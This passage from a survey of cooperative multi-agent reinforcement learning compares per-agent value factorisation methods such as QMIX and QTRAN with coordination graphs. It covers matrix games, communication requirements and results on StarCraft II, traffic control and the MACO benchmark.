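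Son and colleagues report that QTRAN found the best joint action in a similar matrix game where VDN and QMIX did not, and that its advantage grew as the penalties for failing to cooperate increased. Satisfying the conditions exactly would mean checking every joint action, so in practice QTRAN only penalises violations in its training loss. Rashid and colleagues found this loss hard to optimise, and QTRAN barely beat independent Q-learning on relatively easy StarCraft II scenarios. Amato adds that the proofs show QTRAN's per-agent values agree with the joint value, but do not show that QTRAN can represent every joint value for which such agreement is possible.

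*Weighted QMIX* (2020) keeps the monotonic mixing network but gives less weight to errors on joint actions that seem poor. The paper proves that two particular weightings recover the correct best joint action. Tao and colleagues show that this can still go wrong when the agents act on their own rankings. They call a joint action a *stable point* if a team that currently prefers it still prefers it after minimising the loss. The best joint action isn't always stable under Weighted QMIX, however small the weight on the others. A two-agent game shows how this can happen:

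| | Agent 2: action 1 | Agent 2: action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: action 1** | 4 | 3 |
| **Agent 1: action 2** | 0 | 3 |

Suppose the team currently prefers the cell worth 4, which has weight 1, while the others have weight $\alpha$, and that it samples all four cells equally. If agent 2 ranks action 1 first, the fit must value action 1 at least as highly as action 2 in the bottom row too. The best fit to that row is then 1.5 in both cells, with an error of $4.5\alpha$. If agent 2 ranks action 2 first, the fit matches the bottom row exactly and only has to give the two top cells a shared value close to 4. Its error is below $\alpha$, so this fit is always better. The best joint action is still tied for the highest value, but agent 2's ranking selects the cell worth 3.

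The multi-round method of Tao and colleagues does find the best joint action in the climbing game. A first round of monotonic fitting under uniform play selects the cell worth 5. In the second round, each reward is replaced by its improvement on 5, or by 0 if there is none:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| **Action 2** | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Action 3** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

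The penalties of −30 are gone, and the best monotonic fit now selects the cell worth 11. A third round brings no improvement, so the team keeps that choice.

In 2026 Tao and colleagues tested this on random one-step games in which only a few joint actions have positive rewards and a single deviating agent causes a large loss. With three agents and five actions each, their method always found the optimum, QTRAN and Weighted QMIX earned moderate rewards, and QMIX earned close to the smallest positive reward. With five agents and eight actions each, only 8 of 32,768 joint actions have positive rewards, and even the multi-round method often failed to find them. The method depends on a separate network that estimates the value of every joint action, so clipping cannot reveal a good joint action that the network has never learned about.

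Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Monotonicity* that the constraint on the mixing network is unnecessary. They removed it from QMIX and trained with ε-greedy exploration on two games with three actions per agent. In the harder game, the best joint action earns 12 and a safe action earns 10 whatever the other agent does. Standard QMIX learned to take the safe action. The unconstrained version learned the true rewards almost exactly, and each agent's own values were highest for the action that leads to 12. Neither version succeeds under uniformly random play, because an unconstrained mixing network can fit every reward perfectly even when the agents' own values rank the wrong joint action highest.

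The theory in the paper doesn't explain this success. Its claim is that when exploration is nearly greedy, a perfect fit with wrong rankings is a saddle point from which training escapes. But the loss is a weighted average of squared errors, which can't be negative, so a perfect fit, where the loss is zero, is a minimum and not a saddle point. The experiments may still show that greedy exploration steers training towards good solutions before it reaches a perfect fit.

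### Adding a mixing network to the graph

Coordination graphs can also gain from non-linear mixing. *Non-Linear Coordination Graphs* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a game in which four agents choose A or B, and the team earns 0, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 or 8 when zero, one, two, three or four of them choose B. The agents are interchangeable, so any pairwise sum that fitted the game would be a quadratic function of the number of agents choosing B, and no quadratic passes through all five rewards. After training on random play, a deep coordination graph valued the best joint action at 5.89. As in the earlier two-step game, agent 1 could take a safe reward of 7 instead, and it did so because of this undervaluation. The non-linear graph learned a value of 8.02, and agent 1 chose correctly.

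Their method passes the utilities and payoffs through a mixing network, whose hidden units each apply one of two slopes, depending on the sign of the unit's input. Weights after the first layer cannot be negative, which makes the joint value equal to the largest of several linear functions, one for each combination of slopes. To find the best joint action, the team can run max-sum on each linear function and keep the best result. This form can represent the parity game exactly. If $k$ agents choose action 1, the reward is

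$$\max\big(1-k,\;1-(k-2)^2\big),$$

and both expressions are sums of functions over single agents and pairs.

Searching for the best joint action takes longer with a non-linear graph. One decision requires 8 runs of max-sum if the mixing network has three hidden units, and 1,024 if it has ten. Kang and colleagues propose a faster search that maximizes one linear function, checks which slopes the mixing network has at the solution, switches to the linear function with those slopes, and repeats until nothing changes. In their tests, this cut the running time by 50–65% with little loss in value. The non-linear graph outperformed the deep coordination graph and QMIX on a benchmark of coordination tasks, although both graph methods used complete graphs, on which max-sum can fail to find the best joint action.

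### Changing the policy instead of the value

Gupta and colleagues argue that a better value function cannot help if each agent still chooses its action separately. In their example, exactly two of five agents must act. If all five act with the same probability, the team succeeds at most 34.6% of the time. This limit depends on the agents having identical policies. If two designated agents always act and the other three never do, the team succeeds every time, even though each agent still chooses separately.

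Their main test is harder to solve in this way. Each of six agents sees a private random signal between 0 and 1, and the team succeeds only if the two agents with the highest signals act. Their method, Action-Graph Policies, links every available action of every agent in one graph and learns which actions fit together. It succeeded in 95.7% of cases, compared with 23.2% for QMIX and 45.0% for deep coordination graphs, with the other methods in between. In a variant that also penalised agents with similar signals for acting together, it succeeded in about 96% of cases, while the other methods did worse than in the main test. Without the links between different agents' actions, it did no better than the other methods.

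Much of this advantage comes from the links sharing what each agent has observed. Every agent can then compare its signal with the rest, whereas each QMIX agent sees only its own. Gupta and colleagues calculate a limit of 32.9% for agents that act separately, and QMIX's result is consistent with it.

Deep coordination graphs are the fairer comparison because they also exchange messages when they act. Pairwise functions can express the right choice in this task. If $k$ agents act, the team could score each joint action by adding those agents' signals and subtracting $(k-2)^2$. This score contains only single-agent and pairwise terms, and it is always highest when the two agents with the highest signals act. The deep coordination graph's 45% must therefore come from its training or its approximate search.

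## What must agents observe and communicate when they act?

An agent with a per-agent value function needs only its own history to act, and it sends nothing. Agents in a coordination graph usually have to exchange messages before every joint action, because one agent's best choice depends on what others choose. They can avoid this only if they all have the same information and each computes the whole joint action. Agents can also use messages to share what others cannot observe, and on some tasks this matters more than coordinating their choices.

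### What each agent needs to know

In the scheme of Guestrin and colleagues, each agent holds one local function and needs to observe only the state variables in that function's scope. In the one-way ring of 30 machines from the earlier section, with one basis function per machine, the graph has no edges, so the agents can choose actions without communicating. Each agent still needs to observe its own machine and the one before it. With basis functions for pairs of neighbouring machines, each agent needs to observe three machines.

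Observation and communication are separate requirements. An agent in a graph without edges may still need to know the state of a neighbour's machine, which requires a sensor or a message. VDN removes this need too by limiting each agent's value function to that agent's own observations.

Agents that use variable elimination must also agree on the elimination order, which determines who sends tables to whom. Guestrin and colleagues write that the necessary communication bandwidth is the induced width of the graph, which is best read as a number of agents rather than an amount of data. With an induced width of $w$ and $m$ actions per agent, each agent's choice depends on the announced actions of at most $w$ others, but the table it sends beforehand can have $m^w$ entries. In the square grid of 100 agents with six actions each, one table can have $6^{10}$ entries, or about 60 million. A full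 round of max-plus on the same grid takes 2,160 numbers, sent in 360 messages of six numbers each.

Variable elimination can also require agents to communicate when they share no edge in the original graph. If they are out of radio range of each other, other agents have to relay the tables. Max-plus sends messages only along the original edges.

### Counting the messages

On small graphs, elimination can need less communication than max-plus. Suppose that each agent $i$ in the loop of four agents with two actions each holds $Q_i$. Each function depends on something only its holder can see, so the agents have to resend its values at every time step.

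Agent 2 first sends $Q_2$ to agent 4, which adds $Q_4$ and sends the table $e_4$ to agent 3. Agent 3 sends $e_3$ to agent 2. Agent 2 also receives $Q_1$ from agent 1, and sends $e_2$ back. These five tables contain 18 numbers. Agent 1 then announces its action to agents 2 and 3, agent 2 announces its action to agents 3 and 4, and agent 3 announces its action to agent 4. The following table compares this with the alternatives:

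| Method | Numbers sent per time step | Messages that must follow one another |
|---|---|---|
| Per-agent values | 0 | 0 |
| Every agent computes the whole joint action | 48 | 1 |
| Choosing in sequence | 5 | 3 |
| Variable elimination | 23 | 7 |
| Max-plus, ten rounds | 176 | 11 |

If every agent computes the whole joint action, each must first send its four values directly to the other three. This takes 48 numbers, but all the messages can be sent at once. If every agent could see everything the functions depend on, none would need to send anything. The figure for max-plus includes 16 numbers sent so that both agents on each edge know their shared payoffs. Choosing in sequence, as in *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning*, needs only the five announcements because the agents have already learned their best replies. However, its guarantee of optimality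 assumes that every agent observes the full state, so agents with private information would have to share that information too.

Deep coordination graphs need more communication because each payoff depends on both agents' histories. If eight agents are connected by all 28 possible edges and each sends a 64-number summary of its history to the other seven, they send 3,584 numbers per time step. Each round of max-plus adds 336 numbers if each agent has six actions.

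### Computing the same answer separately

Kok and Vlassis mention that when communication is restricted, each agent can run its own copy of variable elimination if the agents have enough common knowledge. Every agent then needs all the local functions and the current values of all the state variables in them, not just those in its own scope. The agents must also use the same elimination order and break ties by the same fixed rule.

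This method can fail when agents' observations differ even slightly. Suppose the best joint action is (0, 0) in one state and (1, 1) in another, and each of two agents independently misreads the state 10% of the time. In 18% of cases, exactly one agent is wrong, and the two carry out parts of different joint actions. The method also repeats the whole computation for each agent, which takes little computing time on a chain but a lot on a dense graph.

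### Prey that are sometimes harmful

Böhmer and colleagues use the term *artificial decentralisation* for making agents act separately because the joint action space is huge, although the task doesn't require them to. To test how this can hurt performance, they built a game in which eight agents hunt eight prey on a grid. A single agent can catch a prey, but at every time step a fair coin toss decides whether a catch earns 1 or loses 1. The prey look the same either way. An indicator in a randomly chosen corner shows the current result, and an agent can see it only from the nine cells closest to that corner.

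An agent that catches prey without seeing the indicator gets zero reward on average. Remembering the indicator doesn't help, because the next toss is independent of the last. Agents that act separately therefore have to find the right corner, drive prey into it and catch them there when the indicator is favourable. Independent Q-learning, VDN, QMIX and QTRAN all learned policies of this kind at best. QTRAN's joint value function takes every agent's observations as input during training, but each agent still acts on its own observations.

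The fully connected deep coordination graph came close to the best possible return. One agent could stay near the indicator while the others hunted elsewhere, because the payoff function for a scout and a hunter takes both agents' histories as input. It can assign the hunter's catch a high value when the scout sees a favourable toss and a low value otherwise. Ring, line and star graphs did less well, but still much better than the methods with separate agents. In a ring, only two agents share an edge with the scout.

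This advantage comes from shared information and not from coordinated choice. The useful part of the payoff has the form

$$f(a_{\text{hunter}}\mid z_{\text{hunter}},z_{\text{scout}}),$$

where $z$ is the summary of an agent's history. It contains the scout's history but not the scout's action. Since one agent can make a catch alone, the hunter doesn't need to match its action to anyone else's. A sum of single-agent functions could express the same policy if each function also received the scout's observation. Böhmer and colleagues did not test such a version, although Sunehag and colleagues had already built VDN agents with information channels between them. The experiment therefore shows that acting on private observations can be costly, but not that pairwise payoffs are the best remedy.

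A distant hunter cannot learn the result of the current coin toss from training. In the climbing game from the earlier section, by contrast, there is nothing to observe, and the only difficulty is finding the joint action worth 11. Once the agents have found it in training, both can play action 1 forever without communicating.

### Where agents can communicate

Many teams of agents do not need to act separately. Böhmer and colleagues list power, water and heat grids, electronic trading, automatic factories and computer games among the applications that allow central or distributed control. In StarCraft II, one program could easily control every unit, but the standard benchmark requires each unit to act on its own local observations.

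In other applications, agents can communicate, but unreliably. Oliehoek and colleagues warn that communication-based solutions are often brittle and scale poorly with the number of agents, because bandwidth is limited and agents are hard to keep synchronised. The computation itself can run on modest hardware, as Farinelli, Rogers and colleagues (2008) showed in *Decentralised Coordination of Low-Power Embedded Devices Using the Max-Sum Algorithm* by implementing max-sum on low-power wireless sensor chips.

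In sensor network experiments, Zhang and Lesser (2011) found in *Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Networked Distributed POMDPs* that agents that communicated while learning and acting did significantly better than nearly optimal policies without communication. Planners that require an accurate model had computed those policies offline, while the communicating agents had no model. The advantage may come from both shared information and better coordination.

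### Sending fewer messages

Agents can coordinate while communicating with only some of their neighbours. In *Coordinating Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Limited Communication*, Zhang and Lesser (2013) let each agent decide at every step which neighbours to consult. The agent estimates from experience how its neighbours usually act, and calculates how much value it might lose by relying on this estimate. It then consults as few neighbours as it can while keeping the possible loss below a set fraction of its value.

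For example, suppose a sensor earns 80 if its neighbour scans the same area and loses 1 otherwise. If the neighbour scans there 98% of the time anyway, the sensor can expect $0.98\times80-0.02\times1=78.38$ without asking. The possible loss from not asking is 1.62, or about 2% of 80, so the sensor would consult its neighbour if the threshold were 1% but not if it were 5%.

Zhang and Lesser tested this on simulated networks of 5 to 20 sensors that tracked moving targets. Thresholds between 1% and 5% often saved more than 80% of the messages, while performance fell by less than 20%, and in some networks by less than 5%. Late in training on the largest network, raising the threshold from 1% to 5% cut messages more than tenfold, and the reward differed by only about 5%. However, the threshold doesn't reliably limit the loss. On the network of 15 sensors, a threshold of 5% reduced performance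 by about 20%, partly because each agent's estimate assumes that the neighbours it consults will choose the actions that are best for that agent.

It also matters when agents start limiting communication. In one comparison, some teams learned with full communication and cut back only when they acted, while others learned with the restriction in place. On the 20-sensor network, the second group had learned policies suited to limited communication and performed more than 30% better at the same thresholds. With thresholds of 5% and 10%, it also used over 80% fewer messages when acting.

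### Delayed and lost messages

Messages take time even when bandwidth is plentiful. Eliminating 20 agents in a chain from one end to the other takes 19 messages to pass tables along the chain and 19 to announce actions back, all in sequence. At 5 milliseconds per message, this takes 190 milliseconds. Kok and Vlassis note that variable elimination gives no result until its second pass finishes, which makes it unsuitable for some real-time tasks. Max-plus can stop at a deadline, and each agent then takes its current best action.

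The anytime version of max-plus has to calculate the team's actual value, so Kok and Vlassis arrange the agents in a tree that every agent knows in advance. When an agent suspects that the joint action has improved, it sends a request through the tree, and the others hold their actions fixed. The agents then add up their payoffs from the leaves to the root, which sends back the total. For 15 agents, each evaluation takes 42 messages along the tree, plus the messages that tell neighbours in the coordination graph which actions to evaluate.

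A single lost message can change the outcome. In the earlier example with agents 1, 2 and 4 in a line, all three choose action 1 and earn 4. If agent 1's message to agent 2, (1, 3), is lost and agent 2 treats it as zero, agent 2 receives only agent 4's message, (2, 1), which favours action 0. Agents 2 and 4 then choose 0 while agent 1 still chooses 1, and the team earns 2, less than the 3 it would have earned if all three had chosen 0.

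If a message is lost, agents that repeat their messages every round correct the error in the next round. But in Kok and Vlassis's distributed version, an agent sends a message only if it differs from its previous one. If agent 1's message to agent 2 is lost and never changes, agent 2 will never receive it without acknowledgements. In variable elimination, a lost table stops the procedure because the next agent needs it to calculate its own table.

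An agent that loses contact also can't safely fall back on its own utility function. Value can move freely between utilities and payoffs during training, so the utility alone may rank the agent's actions badly. Agents with per-agent value functions avoid these problems when they act because they have no messages to lose. Neither Böhmer and colleagues nor Zhang and Lesser dropped messages in their experiments, and for most of max-sum's history researchers paid little attention to delays and losses, so it is hard to say how much of a graph's advantage would remain if messages were delayed or lost.

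### Training with a graph and acting without one

A team can also use a graph only during training. *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) does this with a graph that has no payoff functions. A neural network assigns every pair of agents a weight for how much one agent's observation should matter to the other. A second network combines the observations according to these weights.

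In one version of the method, each agent's policy uses the combined observations, so the agents have to communicate when they act. In the other, only the critic uses them during training, and the agents act on their own observations. Li and colleagues compared both versions with agents whose critic had no graph but still received every agent's observations. The average success rates over five runs were:

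| Task | No graph | Graph in the critic only | Graph used when acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II, 8 marines against 9 | 65% | 87% | 72% |
| StarCraft II, 3 stalkers against 5 zealots | 94% | 99% | 96% |
| StarCraft II, 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| Traffic junction, easy | 90.2% | 95.6% | 98.1% |
| Traffic junction, medium | 81.3% | 90.8% | 80.5% |
| Traffic junction, hard | 69.4% | 82.2% | 22.8% |

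The agents that acted without communicating did better on four of the six tasks. Communicating agents could in principle ignore what they receive, so extra information cannot lower their best possible result. Their 22.8% on the hard junction must therefore reflect the difficulty of learning to use so much information. Putting a graph in the critic avoids this difficulty, but it doesn't give agents any more information when they act. In the game with harmful prey, agents trained this way would still have to visit the corner themselves.

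On the hard junction, Li and colleagues also tested what the graph contributed to the critic. When they gave every pair of agents the same weight, the success rate fell from 82.2% to 72.0%. When they kept the learned weights but replaced the network that combines observations along the graph with an ordinary one, the rate fell to 70.3%, about the same as with no graph.

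## Which approach has done better on the same tasks?

Neither approach has done better on every task. Coordination graphs have done much better when a reward requires two or more agents to choose matching actions at once, especially if an agent that tries alone loses points. When each agent's action helps the team whatever the others do, as seems to be the case in most StarCraft II battles, per-agent value functions have done about as well. Few comparisons isolate the difference between the two approaches, because one method often had a model of the environment, better information or a way to communicate that the other lacked.

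### Computer networks

In 2001, Guestrin and colleagues compared their planner with distributed rewards and distributed value functions, two methods from Schneider and colleagues in which neighbouring agents share rewards or values. The test used the computer networks described earlier, in which each machine's agent decides when to reboot it. The team earned a reward of 1 whenever a machine finished a process. Rebooting a machine destroyed its running process, but a faulty machine worked more slowly.

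On a star-shaped network and a ring of rings, the planner's policies had significantly higher value than those of either rival method. This held even when the planner used basis functions for single machines only, which give a coordination graph without edges, so each agent chose its action alone, as in the rival methods. Basis functions for pairs of neighbouring machines improved the result further but required the agents to communicate.

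So the planner didn't need coordinated choices to win. It had an exact model of the network, whereas the rivals had to learn from 10,000 steps of experience. But each rival agent had only 18 values to learn, one for each of two actions in nine situations, so a lack of data probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Guestrin and colleagues call the comparison without edges fair because neither side communicated while acting. The planner's agents still had better information, because the value of rebooting a machine depended on the state of its neighbours, and each rival agent saw only its own machine.

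The planner's main advantage was its access to a model. The 2002 article *Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* removed this advantage by using least-squares policy iteration to learn the local functions from samples. With about 600 samples per machine, or 18,000 for a network of 30 machines, the learner also outperformed both rivals, so knowledge of the model was not essential. It still used information about which machines affected one another, and it fitted all the local functions together, while each agent in the rival methods learned its own.

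### Power grids

The same article has a test that shows the effect of the edges more directly. In a simulated power grid, distributors adjust the resistance of their lines so that customers receive the power they need, and the team pays a cost for unmet demand. Linked distributors share a line, so one can undo what the other does. On grid A, one of the four in the test, the average costs were:

| Method | Average cost |
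|---|---|
| Random actions | 29.70 |
| Distributed rewards | 41.00 |
| Distributed value functions | 17.17 |
| Least-squares learning, no pairwise terms | 28.19 |
| Least-squares learning, pairwise terms | 0.08 |

The last two rows come from the same learning method, which did little better than random play without pairwise terms but removed almost all of the cost with them. This is good evidence that a sum of single-agent functions was too restrictive for this grid, at least with the basis functions the designers chose.

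The rows for the two rival methods are harder to interpret because Guestrin, Lagoudakis and Parr took the figures from the 1999 paper by Schneider and colleagues, who used more data and defined the agents differently. The extra data should have helped the rival methods, but the different agents could have made the task easier or harder. Distributed value functions also did much better than least-squares learning without pairwise terms, so agents with separate value functions can do better than 28.19 on this grid.

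### Twelve agents and a single decision

Kok and Vlassis deliberately chose tasks in which the team has to find a specific combination of actions at every step. They believe that in earlier experiments, including those from 2002, each agent could instead find its best action from the state alone.

Their first task has 12 agents with four actions each, and no state. Every edge of a random graph has its own table of rewards. One pair of actions on each edge gives a reward between 5 and 15. If only one of the two agents chooses its action from this pair, the reward is 0. The other combinations give between 0 and 10. Both agents on an edge receive its reward, and each agent observes only the total over its own edges.

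These rewards mislead agents that learn separately. If a neighbour acts at random, an agent that plays its part of the special pair earns 2.5 on average, because the neighbour completes the pair a quarter of the time and the special reward averages 10. Any other action earns 3.75 on average, even though the special pair is the best combination on about 60% of edges. This problem is called relative overgeneralisation, and it also occurs in the climbing game.

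Kok and Vlassis generated 480 graphs and let each method learn for 15,000 steps. The table gives the final reward as a percentage of the best possible:

| Method | 1 to 2 neighbours | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learners | 87.0 | 85.7 | 84.7 | 83.7 |
| Random play, remembering the best joint action | 92.7 | 91.4 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| Coordinated reinforcement learning | 41.1 | 44.2 | not run | not run |
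| Sparse cooperative Q-learning, agent tables | 100.0 | 99.8 | not run | not run |
| Edge tables, agent-based update, exact search | 99.2 | 98.4 | 98.0 | 97.7 |
| Edge tables, agent-based update, max-plus | 99.1 | 98.2 | 97.2 | 96.5 |
| Edge tables, edge-based update, exact search | 98.4 | 96.1 | 94.2 | 92.6 |

The independent learners did worse than a random search, which learns no values. The search tried at most 15,000 of the 17 million joint actions and kept the best one it found. Random search works here only because the task has a single state and fixed rewards, but its result shows that 87% is not an impressive score on this task. Distributed value functions are identical to independent learning here, since there is no next state whose values could be passed on.

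The independent learners struggled because of the moving-target problem, which kept their joint policy oscillating. Selfishness doesn't explain their result, because the task is a network coordination game, where a change of action that raises one agent's own reward also raises the team's.

Coordinated reinforcement learning used the same graph as the successful methods but did no better than agents that choose at random, because its values grew without limit, as described earlier. A lower learning rate would probably have prevented this, so the result is weak evidence against learning from the team reward. It does show that a method whose graph can represent the rewards can still do worse than independent learners if its learning rule is unstable.

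The successful versions also took longer to run. Independent learners finished in under a second, while agent tables needed more than a day once agents had over three neighbours on average. Edge tables with max-plus avoided this exponential growth and earned only slightly less reward than with the exact search.

### Tracking targets with sensors

The second task of Kok and Vlassis has several steps per episode. Eight sensors stand in two rows of four, with two moving targets between them. At each step a sensor can focus to its left, focus to its right or do nothing, and focusing gives a reward of $-1$. A target loses one of its three units of energy when at least three of the four surrounding sensors focus on it. When its energy runs out, the target is captured and three of these sensors receive a reward of 10 each. A perfect team captures both targets in three steps, for a total reward of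 $60-18=42$.

Each method learned for 10,000 episodes. The following averages cover the last 100 episodes of ten runs and include the random actions that the agents took to explore:

| Method | Reward per episode | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy, written by hand | 38.5 | 3.8 |
| Edge tables, edge-based update, exact search | 28.9 | 8.1 |
| Edge tables, edge-based update, max-plus | 27.7 | 8.8 |
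| Agent tables, exact search | 24.8 | 6.4 |
| One table of all joint actions | 19.1 | 7.1 |
| Distributed value functions | 17.0 | 22.4 |
| Independent learners | 6.0 | 31.1 |

The methods with edges earned the most reward. Distributed value functions, which pass values between neighbours, earned almost three times as much as independent learning, although neither method lets an agent consider another agent's choice within the same step. Both kept oscillating and needed several times as many steps as the other methods to capture the targets.

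A capture needs three sensors, so functions over pairs cannot fully express its value. They still did better than the agent tables and the full table, which can express it. The full table has 6,561 joint actions for each of 37 states. Its learner found a joint action that captured the targets quickly and kept repeating it, although some of the sensors focused unnecessarily. Learning that the team didn't need them would have taken many more than 10,000 episodes. The agent tables had the same problem to a lesser extent, because each of the four middle sensors had to learn values for 729 action combinations in every state. With limited experience, a simpler, slightly wrong function can therefore lead to a better policy than a more accurate one.

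All the methods in this experiment received individual rewards. Kok and Vlassis didn't test coordinated reinforcement learning, which uses the team's total reward, because they expected its values to grow without limit again. The results therefore don't show how the graph would have done with only a team reward.

### Hunters that lose points for acting alone

Böhmer and colleagues provide the clearest test of the graph's edges, and their agents do learn from a team reward. Eight hunters chase eight prey on a 10 by 10 grid. If two hunters next to a prey try to catch it in the same step, the team earns 10, and the prey and both hunters leave the grid. The team can therefore make at most four catches, worth 40 in total. If a hunter tries alone, the team receives a penalty, which the researchers varied between experiments.

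The baseline was VDN, which in this case was simply the deep coordination graph with its edges removed. Both versions used the same training and the same network for the agents' histories. Their results over eight runs depended on the penalty:

| Penalty for a lone attempt | Sum of per-agent values (VDN) | Fully connected deep coordination graph |
|---|---|---|
| None | As good as the graph | As good as VDN |
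| Moderate | Increasingly unreliable | Reliably close to the best return |
| 1.5 or more | Complete failure | Reliably close to the best return |

A short calculation shows why the penalty matters so much. Suppose two hunters stand next to the same prey, and one of them chooses among its six actions at random. If the other tries to catch the prey, it succeeds one time in six. With a penalty of 2, its average reward is

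$$\frac{1}{6}\times 10-\frac{5}{6}\times 2=0,$$

which is no better than standing still. During early exploration there is often no second hunter nearby, so an attempt loses points on average even at smaller penalties. VDN's hunters then learn to avoid catching, and once they stop trying, they never find out that a joint attempt pays. A payoff function can give a high value to the case in which both hunters try and a low value to the case in which only one does.

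Missing information cannot explain VDN's failure. Two hunters next to the same prey are at most two cells apart, so each is within the five-by-five area the other sees. They could catch prey without communicating if they had learned when to try. The graph's payoff functions can use both agents' histories, but they could also do so when there was no penalty, and the graph had no advantage in that case.

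Böhmer and colleagues also tested other methods at a penalty of 2. QMIX and independent Q-learning scored 0, like VDN. QMIX's more flexible mixing didn't help, because whether a hunter should try to catch the prey depends on what its partner does in the same step. QTRAN, which estimates a value for the whole joint action, learned the task but needed more experience than the coordination graph.

A coordination graph with separate parameters for each pair of agents learned this game very slowly, so the advantage came from combining pairwise payoffs with parameter sharing.

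### StarCraft II

In StarCraft II, the same method roughly tied with its rivals. Böhmer and colleagues tested it on six combat maps, where teams of three to about ten units faced opponents ranging from 5 Zealots to 32 Banelings. The coordination graph performed about as well as VDN on almost all of them. When the researchers added a function of the full state during training, both methods improved on many maps, and the graph then matched QMIX overall. It was clearly better than QMIX on MMM2, a very hard map with three types of unit, and it learned faster on an easy map with many Banelings. QMIX was better on the map where three Stalkers fight five Zealots.

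The researchers conclude that relative overgeneralisation probably isn't much of a problem in these battles. This is plausible, because a unit that fires alone still damages the enemy, whereas a hunter that attacks alone loses points. Focusing fire on one enemy works better, but agents can learn to do it gradually. For the map with three Stalkers, the researchers suggest that such a small team gains little from pairwise payoffs and more from QMIX's state-dependent mixing, although they admit that the reason for QMIX's advantage is hard to identify.

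The graph's use of rank-one payoffs in StarCraft II probably doesn't explain the tie, even though they are more restrictive than a full payoff table. In the hunting game with a penalty of 2, the graph learned faster with rank-one payoffs than with the full table and reached equally good policies.

The comparison was also fair to QMIX. The researchers updated the networks after every episode, which made QMIX perform significantly better than in earlier published results. The graph's additional functions did not slow learning on maps where they weren't needed. But the graph required units to exchange messages during battle, and on most maps the team did no better than with VDN.

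### Traffic signals

In *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Urban Traffic Control Using Coordination Graphs*, Kuyer, Whiteson and colleagues (2008) assigned an agent to each intersection and connected two agents in the coordination graph if a road ran directly between their intersections. A simulator tracked every vehicle, and the agents received a shared reward of −1 for each vehicle that stood still during a time step.

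Their method extends TC-1, an earlier controller by Wiering. Both learn a model of how vehicles move and use it to estimate how long a vehicle at a given position will wait. TC-1 bases this estimate on the lights at the vehicle's own intersection. The new method also takes into account the lights at a neighbouring intersection, and its agents choose their settings using three rounds of max-plus per step. A third controller, TC-SBC, has no edges but gives each agent information about whether the road a vehicle is due to enter is congested.

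Kuyer and colleagues expected coordination to help when traffic is heavy and few vehicles are local, meaning that few cross only one intersection. They tested this by changing the vehicles' destinations in one scenario and the road network in another, so that every vehicle had to cross at least two intersections. On networks without local traffic, max-plus outperformed both other controllers. On a small network of three intersections with some local traffic, it did about as well as TC-1.

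The difference arises because, when a road between two intersections is full, a green light at its entrance achieves nothing unless the light at its exit is also green. The value of one agent's action therefore depends on the other's action in the same step. This dependence doesn't matter for a vehicle that crosses only one intersection. TC-SBC's agents receive a single bit about a road's congestion but still choose their actions separately. This information did not make up for the lack of coordination, though a single bit describes a road only crudely and also gives the agents more states to learn about.

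These results apply to heavy traffic. In light traffic, simple rules such as giving way to the longest queue already worked well. Kuyer and colleagues argue that most vehicles in a real city cross several intersections, which would favour coordination. *A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods* (2019) similarly says that agents that learn individually can coordinate in simple environments, but that communication is especially important where intersections are close together and traffic changes quickly.

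Later work has mostly kept the approximate search. According to *A Taxonomy of Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2023), variable elimination takes too long for real-time control. That is fair for a large city grid, but on a single main road the signals form a chain, and variable elimination is fast.

### Newer benchmarks

More recent comparisons use tasks that researchers designed to make coordination difficult. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Context-Aware Sparse Coordination Graphs*, collected classic coordination problems, made them harder and published them as the Multi-Agent Coordination (MACO) benchmark. *Deep Meta Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* compares nine methods on four of its tasks:

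- In Gather, five agents must meet at one of three goals. Only agents that start near the right goal know which one it is, and the team loses heavily if it splits up.
- In Disperse, twelve agents choose among four hospitals at every step. One hospital needs a certain number of agents, and this number changes.
- In Pursuit, ten predators hunt prey that only two or more can catch together, with a penalty for failed attempts.
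- In Hallway, groups of agents move along corridors and must reach the goal at the same time as the rest of their own group, without getting in the way of other groups.

VDN and QMIX failed to learn useful policies on Gather, Pursuit and Hallway. The other seven methods add something to separate per-agent values, and their results varied widely. The scores are success rates for Gather and Hallway, the average reward for Disperse, where values closer to zero are better, and the number of prey caught for Pursuit:

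| Method | What it adds | Gather | Disperse | Pursuit | Hallway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep meta coordination graph | Pairwise payoffs and shared observations | 98% | −1.4 | 4.6 | 99% |
| Deep coordination graph | Pairwise payoffs | 78% | −2.0 | 4.4 | 98% |
| Non-linear coordination graph | Pairwise payoffs, mixed non-linearly | 99% | −2.2 | 3.0 | 65% |
| Context-aware sparse graph | Pairwise payoffs on selected edges | 67% | −1.8 | 3.5 | 5% |
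| Deep implicit coordination graph | Shared observations | 97% | −0.4 | 0.0 | 82% |
| GACG | Groups of agents that share information | 83% | −1.0 | 0.0 | 2% |
| VAST | Values for groups of agents | 85% | −3.0 | 0.0 | 0% |

The new method in the first row did not do best on every task, although the paper describes it as consistently better than strong graph-based methods. The implicit graph did best on Disperse, and the non-linear graph reached a slightly higher final score on Gather but took a million episodes instead of 180,000. The older deep coordination graph was almost as good on Pursuit and Hallway and took about half as long to train (12 and 14 hours, compared with 24 and 30).

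Small differences in the table mean little, since each result comes from four runs and the rival methods used their standard settings. Results can also differ between papers. Kang and colleagues, who introduced the non-linear graph, found that it outperformed the deep coordination graph on coordination tasks, but in this table it did so only on Gather.

Action-Graph Policies achieved the highest final return, averaged over five runs, in all six of Gupta and colleagues' particle environments, where agents move and communicate in a continuous space. The older methods in the comparison included independent Q-learning, VDN, QMIX and deep coordination graphs. Most were again competitive in some environments and poor or unstable in others.

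The larger differences on the MACO tasks suggest what kind of help agents need in each one. In Gather, they seem to need shared observations, because the main difficulty for most agents is not knowing the right goal. The implicit graph, which shares observations across the team but has no payoff functions, reached 97%, compared with 78% for the deep coordination graph. QMIX also improved clearly on Gather when researchers added the new method's way of sharing observations.

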